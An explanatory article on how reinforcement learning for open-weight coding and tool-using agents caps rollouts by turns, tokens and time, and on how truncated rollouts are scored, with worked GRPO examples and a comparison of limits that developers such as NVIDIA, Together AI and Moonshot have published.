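# Rollout length limits, truncation and turn budgets in open-weight agentic reinforcement learning

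## What an agentic rollout is and what can cut it short

A language model becomes an agent when a surrounding program lets it use tools, for example to run a shell command, read the output, edit a file and run the command again. Developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, often teach them this kind of work by reinforcement learning. The model attempts the same task several times, an automatic check scores each attempt, and the training algorithm updates the parameters to make the behaviour in the better attempts more likely. A rollout is one complete attempt, including all the model's messages and the tool results.

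Some rollouts would go on almost indefinitely, so training systems set caps, or fixed limits, on a rollout's turns, running time or tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). A rollout terminates when the model submits its work or the task reaches a real end state, and is truncated when it hits a cap. Truncation complicates training because the algorithm still has to handle the attempt, even though nobody knows what the model would have done with more room.

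### From issue text to submitted patch

Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025) trained a 72-billion-parameter model to fix bugs in Python projects. Their paper, *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, includes the full text of one task, which comes from DeepChem, a library for machine learning in chemistry. A user had built a dataset of ten rows, removed one row, written the result back and asked for the dataset's shape, but the library still reported ten rows.

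A rollout on this task starts with a sandbox, an isolated environment that holds the repository as it stood before the fix. The harness (the program that runs the model's tool calls and enforces the limits) puts a system prompt and the issue text into the model's context. In each turn, the model writes some reasoning and one command, and the harness runs the command and appends the output, including any error messages, to the context. The model's next message builds on everything in the context so far.

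The system prompt advises the model to reproduce the error first. So a sensible rollout might begin with a script copied from the user's example, which prints a ten where a nine should be. A few turns of searching lead to the right file, an edit follows, and the script now prints nine. The model then calls `submit`, which takes no arguments and ends the session. Only now do the tests run. For this issue the test repeats the user's steps and checks for nine rows, and the reference fix is a single added line. A patch that passes earns a reward of 1 and any other patch earns 0, with no credit for having found the right file. (Golubev and colleagues also subtract a penalty for length.)

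Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025), another openly documented coding agent, has much the same loop. Its four tools are a shell, a search tool, a file editor and a submit call, and the reward is again 1 or 0. The tests have a time limit, so a correct patch also scores 0 if its tests run past the limit.

Harnesses differ on what counts as a turn, so the same turn cap can allow quite different amounts of work. In *SPROUT* (2026), a system for long software tasks, one message can hold several tool calls, which the harness executes in order. Golubev and colleagues allow one command per message and return an error if the model writes two. *EHR-RobustGym* (2026), a training environment for agents that work with clinical records, counts every model response it accepts as a turn, including empty and invalid ones and the final submission.

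### From rewards to updates

A reward of 1 is hard to interpret on its own, since the bug may have been trivial, so training needs something to compare it with. In proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the older standard method, this comes from a critic, a second network that estimates how much reward to expect from each point in the rollout. As Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026) explain in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, the critic has to be about as large as the model it evaluates, and it becomes unstable when rewards are rare or binary.

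Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) drops the critic. The system runs several rollouts on the same task, ten for Golubev and colleagues and eight for Together AI, and uses their average reward as the baseline. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) describes the PPO family as dominant in agent training, and GRPO especially, because this substitution makes training simple. The advantage of rollout *i* is

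$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma}$$

where $R_i$ is its reward, $\bar{R}$ the group's average and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the group's rewards. (Implementations add a tiny constant to $\sigma$ to avoid dividing by zero.) The leave-one-out variant compares each rollout with the average of the others only. With *K* rollouts in the group,

$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R_j$$

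In an example with four rollouts on the DeepChem bug, rollout A submits a working patch, B and C submit broken ones, and D reaches the turn cap without submitting. We assume for now that the system scores D as a failure.

| Rollout | How it ended | Reward | GRPO advantage | Leave-one-out advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Submitted, tests pass | 1 | +1.73 | +1.00 |
| B | Submitted, tests fail | 0 | −0.58 | −0.33 |
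| C | Submitted, tests fail | 0 | −0.58 | −0.33 |
| D | Turn cap, no submission | 0 | −0.58 | −0.33 |

The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so A gets 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73. Under leave-one-out, A's baseline is 0 because the other three scored 0, while the baseline for B, C and D is one third each.

Training makes a rollout's tokens more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. PPO's clipping rule, which GRPO keeps, removes the incentive to move any token's probability outside a set range. The leave-one-out estimate can be used in the same clipped update, a combination called LOOP, which *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as a method for multi-turn agents. Together AI also uses leave-one-out but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, arguing that this distorts the balance between hard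 and easy problems.

Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, a limitation that *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026) aims to fix. If A spent six turns in the wrong file before finding the bug, training makes those six turns more likely along with the fix. It also makes D's thirty turns of sound investigation less likely if D then reached its limit before finishing. Golubev and colleagues acknowledge that applying one advantage to thousands of tokens gives noisy updates.

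A group with identical rewards provides no training signal because every advantage is zero, and this happens often. Tang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model*, trained a 9-billion-parameter coding model with different kinds of written hints. Only 46.5% of groups contained both successes and failures with one kind of hint, and 39.0% with another. So a reward of zero for rollout D has an effect only if some other rollout in the group succeeded.

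### Why tool results stay out of the loss

In a rollout, the model writes the reasoning and commands, and the sandbox returns the file listings and test logs. Training code applies loss masking to the sandbox's output, which gives those tokens zero weight in the update. The tokens still remain in the context the model uses to generate its next message.

The reason follows from the mathematics. The probability of a whole rollout $\tau$ is a product, so its logarithm is a sum:

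$$\log p_\theta(\tau) = \log \rho_0(s_0) + \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) + \sum_t \log P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

The first term covers the starting state, the second covers the model's actions, and the third covers the environment's responses. Only the second depends on the model's parameters $\theta$, so the other two vanish when Shen and colleagues differentiate the sum with respect to $\theta$. For example, whether a test log appears after the command `pytest` depends on the code in the repository, and changing the parameters doesn't alter how the sandbox runs the command. Training on the log would push the model to write test logs itself.

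*R-Search* (2025), which trains a model to use a search engine, argues on practical grounds that retrieved text adds noise to the gradient and pulls training away from its objective. *Search-R1* (2025) tested this by training a 7-billion-parameter model with and without masking the retrieved text. Training was more stable with masking, and the resulting model consistently scored higher. Both papers study search rather than coding, but the derivation is the same for any tool.

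Tokens masked from the loss still count toward the model's token budget, so a command that prints an enormous file can use up a large part of it. Tang and colleagues found that limiting how much text a single tool call returns saves context for later repair steps.

### Stop reasons

A well-designed harness records why each rollout ended. There are six common stop reasons, and the model has much more influence over some than others.

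| Stop reason | What happens | The model's influence |
|---|---|---|
| Submission | The model calls the submit tool | Full |
| Turn cap | The last allowed turn passes without a submission | Large: it can waste fewer turns or submit earlier |
| Context cap | Messages and tool results together reach the token limit | Large, but tool output also fills the space |
| Per-turn token cap | A single message reaches its length limit | Nearly full |
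| Timeout | The clock runs out on the rollout or its sandbox | Partial: slow commands are the model's doing, server queues are not |
| Infrastructure failure | A server, network connection or sandbox breaks | Little or none |

Several caps usually apply at once, and the first one reached ends the rollout. *Maco-RL* (2026), for instance, lists separate limits for total response tokens, tokens per model call, steps and running time, plus time limits for each tool call and the final check. A submission on the last allowed turn still counts as termination.

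Unlike the other limits on the list, the per-turn token cap doesn't necessarily end the rollout. The harness may treat the cut-off message as an invalid turn and continue, but hitting the cap can still badly hurt performance. *Singularity-Bench* (2026) has AI agents train other agents, and one of the trainers produced a coding model whose reasoning often failed to stop. In 74 of 100 trials, at least one turn reached the 8,192-token limit without a tool call, compared with 24 for the untrained model. The trained model solved 9 tasks, while the untrained model solved 33.

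A timeout can result from the model's behaviour or from the state of the cluster. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *WAR*, describe a training system that releases a sandbox if no request reaches it for a set time. The rollout then ends incomplete, even if the model's next message was only waiting in a queue for a free processor. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) has no turn cap, so a rollout that never submits ends by timeout. Its training run gave zero reward for timeouts, which is reasonable when the model took too long but unfair when the server caused the delay.

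Infrastructure failures are common because each rollout depends on many operations. As *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, the system has to create an environment, wait until it is ready, execute every command and clean up afterwards so that later rollouts start fresh. Together AI launched 512 containers for each training iteration, and when several experiments ran in parallel, the load crashed the software that managed the containers.

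Most developers try to keep such failures out of the rewards. *OpenThoughts-Agent* masks temporary sandbox and network errors. *CUA-Gym* (2026), which trains agents to operate a computer's graphical interface, retries a failed model call up to five times and then discards the rollout. *EHR-RobustGym* halts the affected update until someone resolves the fault. The troubled model in *Singularity-Bench* was trained without such protection. Of its 72 training rollouts, 26 were cancelled trials that carried a reward of zero. This was one of several mistakes in the run, so it can't fully explain the result.

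It is not always clear whether the model or the infrastructure caused a failure. A sandbox may run out of memory because of an infrastructure problem or because the model launched a program that used it all. *OpenThoughts-Agent* scores a rollout as zero when this happens.

### Why caps exist

The most basic limit on a rollout is the context window, the maximum length of text a model can process at once. A rollout that fills it cannot continue unless the harness deletes or summarises earlier turns. Longer windows also require more computing resources to train on. When Golubev and colleagues doubled theirs to about 131,000 tokens, they had to split single rollouts across several processors.

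Memory also runs short during generation. A model caches intermediate results for every token in its context to avoid recomputing them for each new token. According to Xu and colleagues, the cache for one long rollout can grow to tens of gigabytes. The system then has to run fewer rollouts in parallel, or evict some from memory and recompute their caches later.

In synchronous training, every rollout in a batch must finish before the update can begin. If, for example, 511 of 512 rollouts finished in five minutes and the last took an hour, most of the hardware would sit idle for 55 minutes. Xu and colleagues cite a measurement in which the longest response in a batch was tens of times longer than the median. Capping rollouts limits the wait. Developers can also let generation and training overlap, or pause long rollouts and resume them in a later iteration, but the model then trains on text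 that an older version of it wrote.

Caps also cut off rollouts that are making no progress. Golubev and colleagues report that their overlong rollouts often came from a model stuck in a repetitive loop. But the same cap would also stop a model that is one turn away from a working fix.

### What to do with rollout D

When a rollout is truncated, the older methods can use the critic's estimate of the remaining reward in place of the missing ending. GRPO has no critic, so D has to be handled another way, and the obvious options train the model toward different behavior.

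Scoring D as zero, as in the table above, makes everything it did less likely, whether it was looping or making steady progress. If D's unfinished work is instead graded as if D had submitted it, and the tests pass, the group's average rises to 0.5, D's GRPO advantage goes from −0.58 to +1, and the model learns that it can succeed without calling `submit`. Leaving D out of the loss makes its tokens neither more nor less likely, again regardless of whether it was looping or making progress. Over thousands of rollouts, the choice among these options teaches the model when to stop.

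## Limits on turns, tokens and time in open training reports

Rollout D ended at the turn cap. Under another developer's settings, it might have run out of tokens or time first, or finished the task. Developers choose which quantities to limit and how tightly, and many publish only some of their limits.

### What each cap counts

Suppose the task description takes up $p$ tokens, and in turn $i$ the model writes $g_i$ tokens and the tool returns $o_i$ tokens. If the harness never removes anything, the number of tokens in the context after turn $n$ is

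$$C_n = p + \sum_{i=1}^{n} (g_i + o_i)$$

The context cap limits $C_n$. The per-turn token cap limits each $g_i$, which includes the model's reasoning as well as its command. A developer can also limit the total number of tokens the model writes, which is the sum of the $g_i$. A long test log doesn't count toward this total, so "64k tokens" can mean a limit on the context or a limit on what the model writes. The turn cap limits $n$, regardless of how long the turns are.

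Time works in a similar way. If turn $i$ takes $m_i$ seconds to generate, $e_i$ seconds to execute and $q_i$ seconds of waiting for a free server, the rollout has used

$$W_n = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (m_i + e_i + q_i)$$

The cap on wall-clock time per rollout limits this total, unless the harness stops the clock during queues. A cap on time per tool call limits each $e_i$. When a command exceeds this cap, the harness can kill the command, return an error and continue the rollout.

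The time limit on DeepSWE's final tests applies after the model has submitted its patch. Together AI set this limit to five minutes in training. The official evaluation for SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real GitHub issues, allows thirty minutes, so a patch whose tests take ten minutes could fail in training but pass the official evaluation.

All these limits apply whether or not the harness tells the model about them.

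### One bug, three ways to run out

NVIDIA publishes an unusually complete set of rollout limits for its open-weight model Nemotron 3 Super. In the part of training where the model fixes bugs in real repositories, each rollout is limited to 196,608 tokens of context, 200 turns and 3,600 seconds, according to NVIDIA's documentation page *SWE-RL (Stages 2.1–2.2)*.

Imagine three attempts at the DeepChem bug under these caps, each starting from a 5,000-token prompt. The figures for the turns are invented.

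| What the model does | A typical turn | Completed turns | Context used | Time used | What ends the rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the whole test suite after every small edit | 500 tokens written, 15,000-token log, 15 seconds | 12 | 191,000 tokens | 3 minutes | Context cap, in turn 13 |
| Looks through the code with many small commands | 150 tokens written, 250 returned, 5 seconds | 200 | 85,000 tokens | 17 minutes | Turn cap |
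| Rebuilds the environment before every check | 400 tokens written, 600 returned, 620 seconds | 5 | 10,000 tokens | 52 minutes | Time cap, in turn 6 |

The model that keeps rebuilding has used about 5% of its tokens when it reaches the time limit. Doubling the turn cap would not help it or the model that fills its context with logs. A five-minute limit on each command would let the rebuilding model's rollout continue for longer, but it would stop every ten-minute build before it finished. The model would then have to check its fix another way, such as by running a single file.

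Under NVIDIA's caps, a rollout can use all 200 turns only if it averages no more than 983 tokens (196,608 / 200) and 18 seconds (3,600 / 200) per turn. Together AI reports that DeepSWE often used around 2,000 thinking tokens in a single step to locate a bug or plan the fix, compared with 100 to 200 for simple steps like moving through a file. At 2,000 tokens a turn, a rollout would fill NVIDIA's context in under 100 turns even if the tools returned nothing.

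### What developers disclose about training

DeepSWE's training had a context cap, a step cap and a 20-minute timeout, but Together AI's post gives a number only for the timeout. The figures of 64k tokens and 100 steps describe its evaluation. The timeout covers both generation and tool time, so it is hard to reuse on another cluster. If the model writes 40,000 tokens in a rollout at 50 tokens per second, generation takes 800 seconds and leaves 400 for running commands. At 30 tokens per second, generation takes 1,333 seconds, which exceeds the timeout even without any tool time.

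The 72-billion-parameter agent of Golubev and colleagues is easier to compare on tokens, with a context of about 65,000 before they doubled it.

NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Super on bug-fixing rollouts in a separate stage because they take much longer and need much more context than other tasks, and would have slowed down anything trained alongside them. An earlier software stage had a cap of 131,072 tokens, but each task was a single step that the system compared with a reference, so there was no series of turns to limit. NVIDIA's page lists no limits per turn or per tool call for the full rollouts, but it describes a watchdog that kills processes when they use too much memory. The containers share memory with the host machine, so one such process could otherwise affect other rollouts.

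The successor report, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), describes separate teacher models for agentic work and for reasoning. The agentic teacher trained on terminal, software and search tasks, with a limit of two hours per rollout. The reasoning teacher trained mostly on science problems, with a maximum generation length of 131,072 tokens. The different units make sense because a model that only reasons takes time roughly in proportion to the tokens it writes, while an agent can spend an hour compiling and write almost nothing.

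Two hours is six times DeepSWE's limit, but that doesn't mean six times as much work. The models, tasks and hardware all differ.

Some caps apply before training, when developers run a model on candidate tasks to decide which to keep. *Maco-RL* screened its tasks with a limit of 100 or 150 steps and 5,400 seconds. Such limits can affect which tasks end up in the training set. A task that needs 180 steps will look impossible if screening stops at 150, and a developer who discards it for that reason won't learn whether the trained model could have solved it.

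#### Kimi

*Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot AI's report on its open-weight model, describes a maximum token budget for each sample, which depends on the type of task, and a penalty for responses that exceed it. The budget is there because reinforcement learning tends to make responses longer, and outside reasoning tasks the extra length often isn't worth the computation. The report gives no values for the budgets, and its account of reinforcement learning mentions no limit on turns or time. It also doesn't explain whether tool output counts towards the budget, which would make a great difference for a coding agent that reads long logs.

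*Kimi K2.5* (2026) explains how its budgets come about, although again without the numbers. For each problem $x$, the system collects the lengths of the correct responses $y_j$ and takes a chosen percentile $\rho$:

$$\text{budget}(x) = \text{Percentile}\big(\{|y_j| : r(x, y_j) = 1\},\ \rho\big)$$

If the correct responses were 8,000, 10,000, 12,000 and 20,000 tokens long, for example, the 50th percentile would give a budget of 11,000 tokens. The system calculates the budget once at the start of training and keeps it fixed.

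Training then alternates between two phases. In one, the model can write up to a general maximum. In the other, a correct response longer than the budget earns nothing if the model's average accuracy on that problem has reached a threshold. Below the threshold, the model can still use the full maximum. The budget changes the reward but doesn't require the system to stop the model at 11,000 tokens, so it isn't a cap in the sense of the previous section. The report doesn't give the percentile, the accuracy threshold, the length of the phases or the general maximum.

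The same report introduces a different way to count turns. Kimi K2.5 can act as an orchestrator, which hands parts of a task to subagents (other copies of a model) that work in parallel. An ordinary turn cap would charge the orchestrator for every step of every subagent. Moonshot instead limits what it calls critical steps:

$$\text{CriticalSteps} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(S^{(t)}_{\text{main}} + \max_i S^{(t)}_{\text{sub},i}\right)$$

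Here $t$ numbers the stages of the task, $S_{\text{main}}$ is the number of steps the orchestrator takes in a stage, usually one, and $S_{\text{sub},i}$ is the number that subagent $i$ takes. If the orchestrator uses one step to start three subagents, and they take 10, 20 and 30 steps, the stage counts as 1 + 30 = 31 critical steps, although the agents take 61 steps in total. If a single subagent did the same 60 steps in sequence, the stage would count as 61 critical steps, so the cap favours splitting up the work. It limits something close to elapsed time but only loosely limits the amount of computation. Moonshot applied the constraint in training and evaluation, but the report doesn't give the training limit.

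For the newest model, *Kimi K3* (2026) describes "million-token agentic RL with persistent rollout and sandbox states". A million tokens is also the size of the model's context window. It is much more than NVIDIA's 196,608 tokens, but this description doesn't include a limit on the number of turns or hours in a rollout.

The launch post from Kimi (2026) gives evaluation limits of 100 turns on MCP Atlas, a tool-use benchmark, and 24 hours per model on a test of optimising GPU code.

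The table lists the settings. "Not stated" means the developer either mentions a limit without giving its value or does not mention that kind of limit when describing the setup.

| Agent or model | Purpose | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE, from Together AI | Training | 20 minutes per rollout; 5 minutes for final tests; context and step values not stated |
| 72-billion-parameter agent of Golubev and colleagues | Training | About 65,000 tokens of context, later about 131,000 |
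| Nemotron 3 Super, from NVIDIA | Training | 196,608 tokens of context; 200 turns; 3,600 seconds per rollout; limits per turn and per tool call not stated |
| Agentic teacher in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* | Training | 2 hours per rollout |
| *Kimi K2* | Training | Token budget by type of task, values not stated; turn and time caps not stated |
| *Kimi K2.5* | Training | Token budget per problem, general token maximum and critical-step limit, values not stated |
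| *Maco-RL* | Task screening | 100 or 150 steps; 5,400 seconds |
| DeepSWE, from Together AI | Evaluation | 64k tokens of context; 100 steps |
| *Kimi K2* | Evaluation | 8,192 output tokens in most tests; 128K context for long-context tests |
| *Kimi K2.5* | Evaluation | 256k tokens of context by default; 100 steps for computer use |
| Kimi K3, from Kimi | Evaluation | 100 turns on MCP Atlas; up to 24 hours for code optimisation |

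### Removing old text from the context

The formula for $C_n$ assumes that everything stays in the context. Many harnesses now use context management, deleting or summarising old text when the context gets too full. A rollout can then process far more text in total than the window can hold at once, so its length is limited by the turn or time cap rather than the context cap.

The model that runs the whole test suite after every edit reached the context cap in turn 13 because its context still held a dozen old logs, most of them useless by then. If the harness kept only the latest log, each turn would add just the 500 tokens that the model writes. After 200 turns the context would hold 5,000 + 200 × 500 + 15,000 = 120,000 tokens, well under NVIDIA's cap. At 15 seconds a turn, the rollout would take 50 minutes, which also fits within the hour. The model would reach the turn limit before the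 context cap, with nearly seventeen times as many attempts at a fix.

*Kimi K2.5* uses a version of this on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions. Once the context passes a threshold, the harness keeps all the model's reasoning but only the most recent round of tool messages. On computer-use tasks, which are limited to 100 steps, the context contains the last three screenshots and all the model's reasoning.

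A harsher method, which Moonshot adopted from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, discards the whole history when the context reaches a threshold. On BrowseComp, a web-research benchmark, Kimi K2.5 scored 60.6% without context management and 74.9% with this method. Without context management, Moonshot counted a task that overflowed the 256k-token context as a failure, so at least part of the gain probably came from attempts that could now continue. Some of it may also have come from clearing away distracting text, but the two scores aren't enough to separate these effects.

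The gap between runs with and without context management nearly disappears with a bigger window. Kimi reports that Kimi K3 scored 90.4 on BrowseComp with a million-token window and no context management, and 91.2 when the harness compacted the context at 300,000 tokens. With a large enough window, compaction doesn't seem to lower the score on this benchmark, and it keeps the context to less than a third of the window.

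Discarding history suits some tasks better than others. A coding agent's edits stay in the sandbox after they are dropped from its context, so it can recover some of its progress by looking at the files. But it loses its reasons for rejecting an idea unless it wrote them down, and may then spend its remaining turns trying the same thing again.

The definition of old text also varies. *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026), which proposes a notation for how agents build their contexts, quotes DeepSeek as saying that DeepSeek-V3.2 keeps its reasoning from one tool result to the next and deletes it when the user sends a new message. This saves space in a conversation with several user messages. But in a typical bug-fixing rollout the user sends only one message, at the beginning, so the reasoning would never be deleted and the context would fill as quickly as it would without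 this rule.

DeepSeek-V4 has a million-token window and also keeps its reasoning across user messages. This gives it more continuity on long tasks, but it also means that the context only grows. A model may not use all of a larger window equally well. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the model's retrieval from its context as highly stable within 128K tokens, about an eighth of the window.

Context management can also conflict with the way a model was trained. Kimi K3 was trained with its full thinking history in context, and Moonshot warns that its output quality may become very unstable if a harness doesn't pass all of that history back. The model's good BrowseComp score under compaction suggests that an orderly summary can avoid the problems caused by careless deletion, though the launch post doesn't compare the two directly. Kimi K2.5's context management for thinking mode didn't work with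 the default harness of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, so Moonshot ran that evaluation with thinking turned off.

A context cap is hard to interpret without knowing how the harness handles history. A cap of 131,072 tokens is a firm limit on rollout length if the harness keeps everything, but it only determines how often the model loses some of its history if the harness compacts.

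### When only the evaluation caps are public

A model's training caps can differ from those in its published evaluation. For DeepSWE, the only limit that Together AI gives for both training and evaluation is the time limit for the final tests, and the two values differ by a factor of six. DeepSWE's evaluation cap of 100 steps therefore doesn't show whether training stopped at 50 steps or 100. Similarly, the 24 hours in Kimi K3's code-optimisation test don't imply that any training rollout lasted that long. A good score may come from a model trained on rollouts as long as those in the evaluation, or from one that keeps working well beyond its training lengths, and the evaluation cap doesn't show which.

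Evaluation caps also don't show how training handled truncated rollouts. Together AI removed them from the loss, while Moonshot penalised over-budget responses when training Kimi K2. Two models with identical evaluation caps could therefore have learned to handle length limits differently.

A cap doesn't fully describe an evaluation unless the report also gives the share of attempts that finished within it. Kimi K2.5 failed 39.4% of BrowseComp tasks without context management, but that figure combines wrong answers with attempts that overflowed the context. A larger window would help if most of the failures were overflows, but not if most were wrong answers. Together AI ran a similar test by varying DeepSWE's context from 16K to 128K tokens, and found that going beyond 32K added at most two percentage points, so context was evidently not the main obstacle. DeepSWE might still have benefited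 from longer rollouts, because if the 100-step cap stayed in place, attempts that reached it would have ended there regardless of context length.

Sometimes a single attempt can't reach all the published limits. *Kimi K2.5* allows 24k tokens per step and 30 steps on ZeroBench, a benchmark of visual puzzles. Thirty full steps would produce 720,000 tokens, nearly three times the default context of 256k. An attempt with long steps would have to end early, so the number of steps available depends on how much the model writes in each.

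It can also be unclear whether a limit applies to each message or to the whole attempt. *Kimi K2* caps output at 8,192 tokens for almost all its evaluations, including multi-turn coding with a shell and an editor. A cap on each message would leave plenty of room for a command and some explanation, but a cap on the whole attempt would leave an agent taking 50 turns only about 160 tokens per turn.

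Parallel agents also make step limits harder to compare. On BrowseComp, Kimi K2.5's orchestrator could take at most 15 steps, but each subagent it created could take up to 100, so a run with ten subagents could exceed 1,000 steps in total. Kimi may therefore have done several times as much work as Nemotron 3 Super, even though its orchestrator's 15-step limit was lower than Nemotron's 200-turn limit.

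## Whether running out of budget counts as failure or as missing data

A rollout that reaches its turn cap without submitting can count as a failure or as missing data, depending on why the cap exists. If the cap is part of the task, the rollout has failed. If the cap exists only because the cluster couldn't run the rollout any longer, nobody knows how it would have ended, so its reward is missing rather than zero.

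### Limits that belong to the task

Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) drew this distinction for simulated robots and small grid worlds in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*. They based it on the job the agent has to do after training. If the agent will always have a fixed amount of time, the time limit is part of its environment, and its input should include the time remaining. If it will work for an indefinite period, and the trainers cut episodes short only to give it more varied experience, the algorithm should estimate the reward that would have followed the cut.

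Hiding the time from an agent can make a task impossible to learn. In the smallest example from Pardo and colleagues, an agent can stay where it is and earn nothing, or jump, which earns one point but lands it in a trap where it loses a point at every later step. The best plan is to wait and jump on the last step, but an agent that can't tell which step is last does best by never jumping.

An agent that sees the remaining time can also take more risks as time runs out. In another example, a driver is nine places from an exit, behind a slow queue. Waiting moves the car forward half the time. Overtaking moves it forward 80% of the time but has a 10% chance of a crash. The agent that saw the remaining time learned to weigh that time against the distance to the exit, while the others learned a fixed behavior for each position. A coding agent faces a similar choice between running the full test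 suite once more and submitting now.

The same skill is harmful if the limit exists only in training. A one-legged robot given 300 steps to travel as far as possible learned to throw itself forward at the end, and would have fallen over if the simulation had continued. But when Pardo and colleagues estimated the reward after the cutoff, a robot trained in episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. They recommend such an estimate whenever something other than the environment ends an episode, so their advice also covers a rollout that stops because a server broke.

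### Estimating the missing reward

If a cut comes at time $T$, the return that an agent can expect from its state $s_t$ at an earlier time $t$ has two parts:

$$V(s_t) = B + \gamma^{T-t}\,\overline{V}(s_T)$$

Here $B$ is the average reward the agent collects before the cut, $\gamma$ discounts later rewards, and $\overline{V}(s_T)$ is the average reward it could still earn from the point where it stopped. Scoring a cut-off rollout as zero drops the second term. In a typical coding task, the only reward comes from the final tests, so the first term is zero and the second term is the entire expected return.

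PPO's critic can supply this term. As Shen and colleagues explain, the algorithm sets the value of the last state to zero if the rollout really ended there and uses the critic's estimate if a cap cut it off. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the report on an open-weight model from the developer StepFun, applies this to language models. The reward for rollout $i$ becomes

$$\hat{R}_i = \begin{cases} V_\phi(s_T) & \text{if a cap cut it off} \\ R_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

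where $V_\phi$ is the critic. StepFun sets the discount factor to 1, so a token's advantage is $\hat{R}_i$ minus the critic's estimate at that token.

This can separate a rollout that was making progress from one that was repeating itself. Suppose the critic estimates D's chance of success at 30% early on. If the failing tests then start to pass and the estimate at the turn cap is 60%, the early tokens get an advantage of 0.6 − 0.3 = +0.3. If D keeps repeating one command and the estimate drops to 5%, they get −0.25. With a reward of zero, the early tokens would get −0.3 in both cases.

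StepFun reports stable training with up to 20% of responses truncated. The method helped most on competition-level problems, where long reasoning makes truncation common. These results come from reasoning problems, and a critic may be less accurate at estimating the value of a half-finished change to a large repository.

The critic is also least reliable at the cap, where this method relies on it most. StepFun's rollouts never exceed 128,000 tokens, so the critic has no outcomes from rollouts that continued past that point and has to generalise from ones that finished earlier. *Truncated Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) avoids this problem when the cut is only temporary. It updates the model from truncated rollouts but delays the critic's updates until the responses are complete, so that the critic learns from real outcomes. This doesn't work with a hard cap because the truncated responses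 are never completed.

GRPO has only the group baseline, which estimates how well the model does from the start of the task, not how promising D looked after its last turn. Assigning D the average reward of the rollouts that finished would make its advantage zero and give the other rollouts the same advantages as if D had never existed. So leaving D out of both the loss and the baseline amounts to guessing that it would have done as well as the average rollout that finished.

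That guess is probably too generous. Before training their own agent in *SWE-Master*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected rollouts from stronger models on four sets of coding tasks. In every set, the success rate fell as the number of turns rose.

In *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) added to GRPO a predictor that is closer to a critic. It compares the actions and tool results of an unfinished rollout with those of finished rollouts on the same task. If the rollout is similar enough to the successes or the failures, the system stops it and assigns the predicted outcome as its reward. They tested this by training an 8-billion-parameter model on customer-service tasks, with three runs per setting.

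| Setting | Computation saved | Success rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 20.8% |
| Ordinary GRPO | – | 35.0% |
| Stops at 80% confidence; 4 of 16 rollouts always run to the end | 10.1% | 35.6% |
| Stops at 80% confidence; starts with example rollouts from another model | 47.3% | 31.9% |
| Stops at 70% confidence; starts with example rollouts from another model | 63.0% | 28.3% |

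Runs with the same setting differed by several points, so the drop to 31.9% could be chance. The method was meant to save computation, but in principle the same predictor could score rollouts that hit a cap. It might not help much, because the predictor never became confident about the rollouts that get that far. It also assigns a full reward of 1 to a rollout with, say, an 80% chance of success, whereas a critic would assign 0.8. On benchmarks outside its training data, it did no better than an untrained version, so a coding agent would need a predictor trained on coding rollouts.

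### Three cases that don't fit neatly

#### A user with a cost limit

If a user will pay for only 50 turns, that limit is part of the task. An agent that needs 60 turns is no use to this user and should learn to finish in fewer, perhaps by running fewer tests.

But other users will have other budgets, and a model trained under one hidden cap may learn habits that suit only that cap. If the cap varied between rollouts and the model could see it, the model could learn to work differently with 50 turns than with 200. Many users would probably also pay for a few more turns if the fix were nearly done. Their limit is flexible, so subtracting a small penalty for each turn from the reward would match their wishes better than counting the rollout as a failure at turn 50.

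#### A cap set by GPU memory

Here the limit seems to have been set purely for convenience in training. When Golubev and colleagues doubled their context length, a rollout that would have been cut off at about 65,000 tokens could continue on the same task. A score of zero at the old limit therefore partly reflected how many tokens the training setup could hold.

Song and colleagues limited both context length and turns in the same run. The context limit was 108,000 tokens in training and 128,000 in evaluation, so a rollout cut off for length in training would have had another 20,000 tokens in evaluation. The turn limit was 150 in both, so a rollout that ran out of turns in training would have failed the evaluation too. The reward formula treats the two cases identically.

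A cap set to save memory in training can also limit the model in use. If the people who download the model run it with the same context window, an attempt that overflows the window will fail for them too, unless their harness compacts the context. The size of the cap alone therefore isn't enough to tell whether it matters only in training.

#### A correct patch that the model never submitted

Early in their reinforcement learning, Song and colleagues found that about 20% of rollouts ran out of turns or tokens. When they tested the unfinished work, about 24.3% of these rollouts contained a correct fix, which would be roughly one in twenty of all rollouts. They attribute this to the model's lack of confidence, which led it to check its work repeatedly, and to its own tests, which were stricter than the task required.

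When a model runs out of budget while still checking code that is already correct, it seems harsh to call the rollout a failure, but the result isn't missing either, since anyone can run the tests. The tests measure whether the work was already done, while a critic estimates the reward the current model would earn if the rollout continued. Even a perfect critic might give this rollout a low value, because a model that would go on checking forever would never earn the reward, however good its code.

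Suppose an agent writes a working fix but runs out of budget before calling `submit`. Whether this should count as a failure depends on what happens at the limit in actual use. If the agent edits the user's files directly, the user still gets the fix. If nothing leaves the sandbox without a call to `submit`, the user gets nothing, and a reward of zero is accurate.

### Telling the model how much is left

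When the limit is part of the task, Pardo and colleagues propose showing the agent how much of its budget remains. Song and colleagues do this after every turn. Their harness returns the command's output along with the current step number, the maximum, and a "Steps Remaining" count, which would be 12 after turn 138 of 150.

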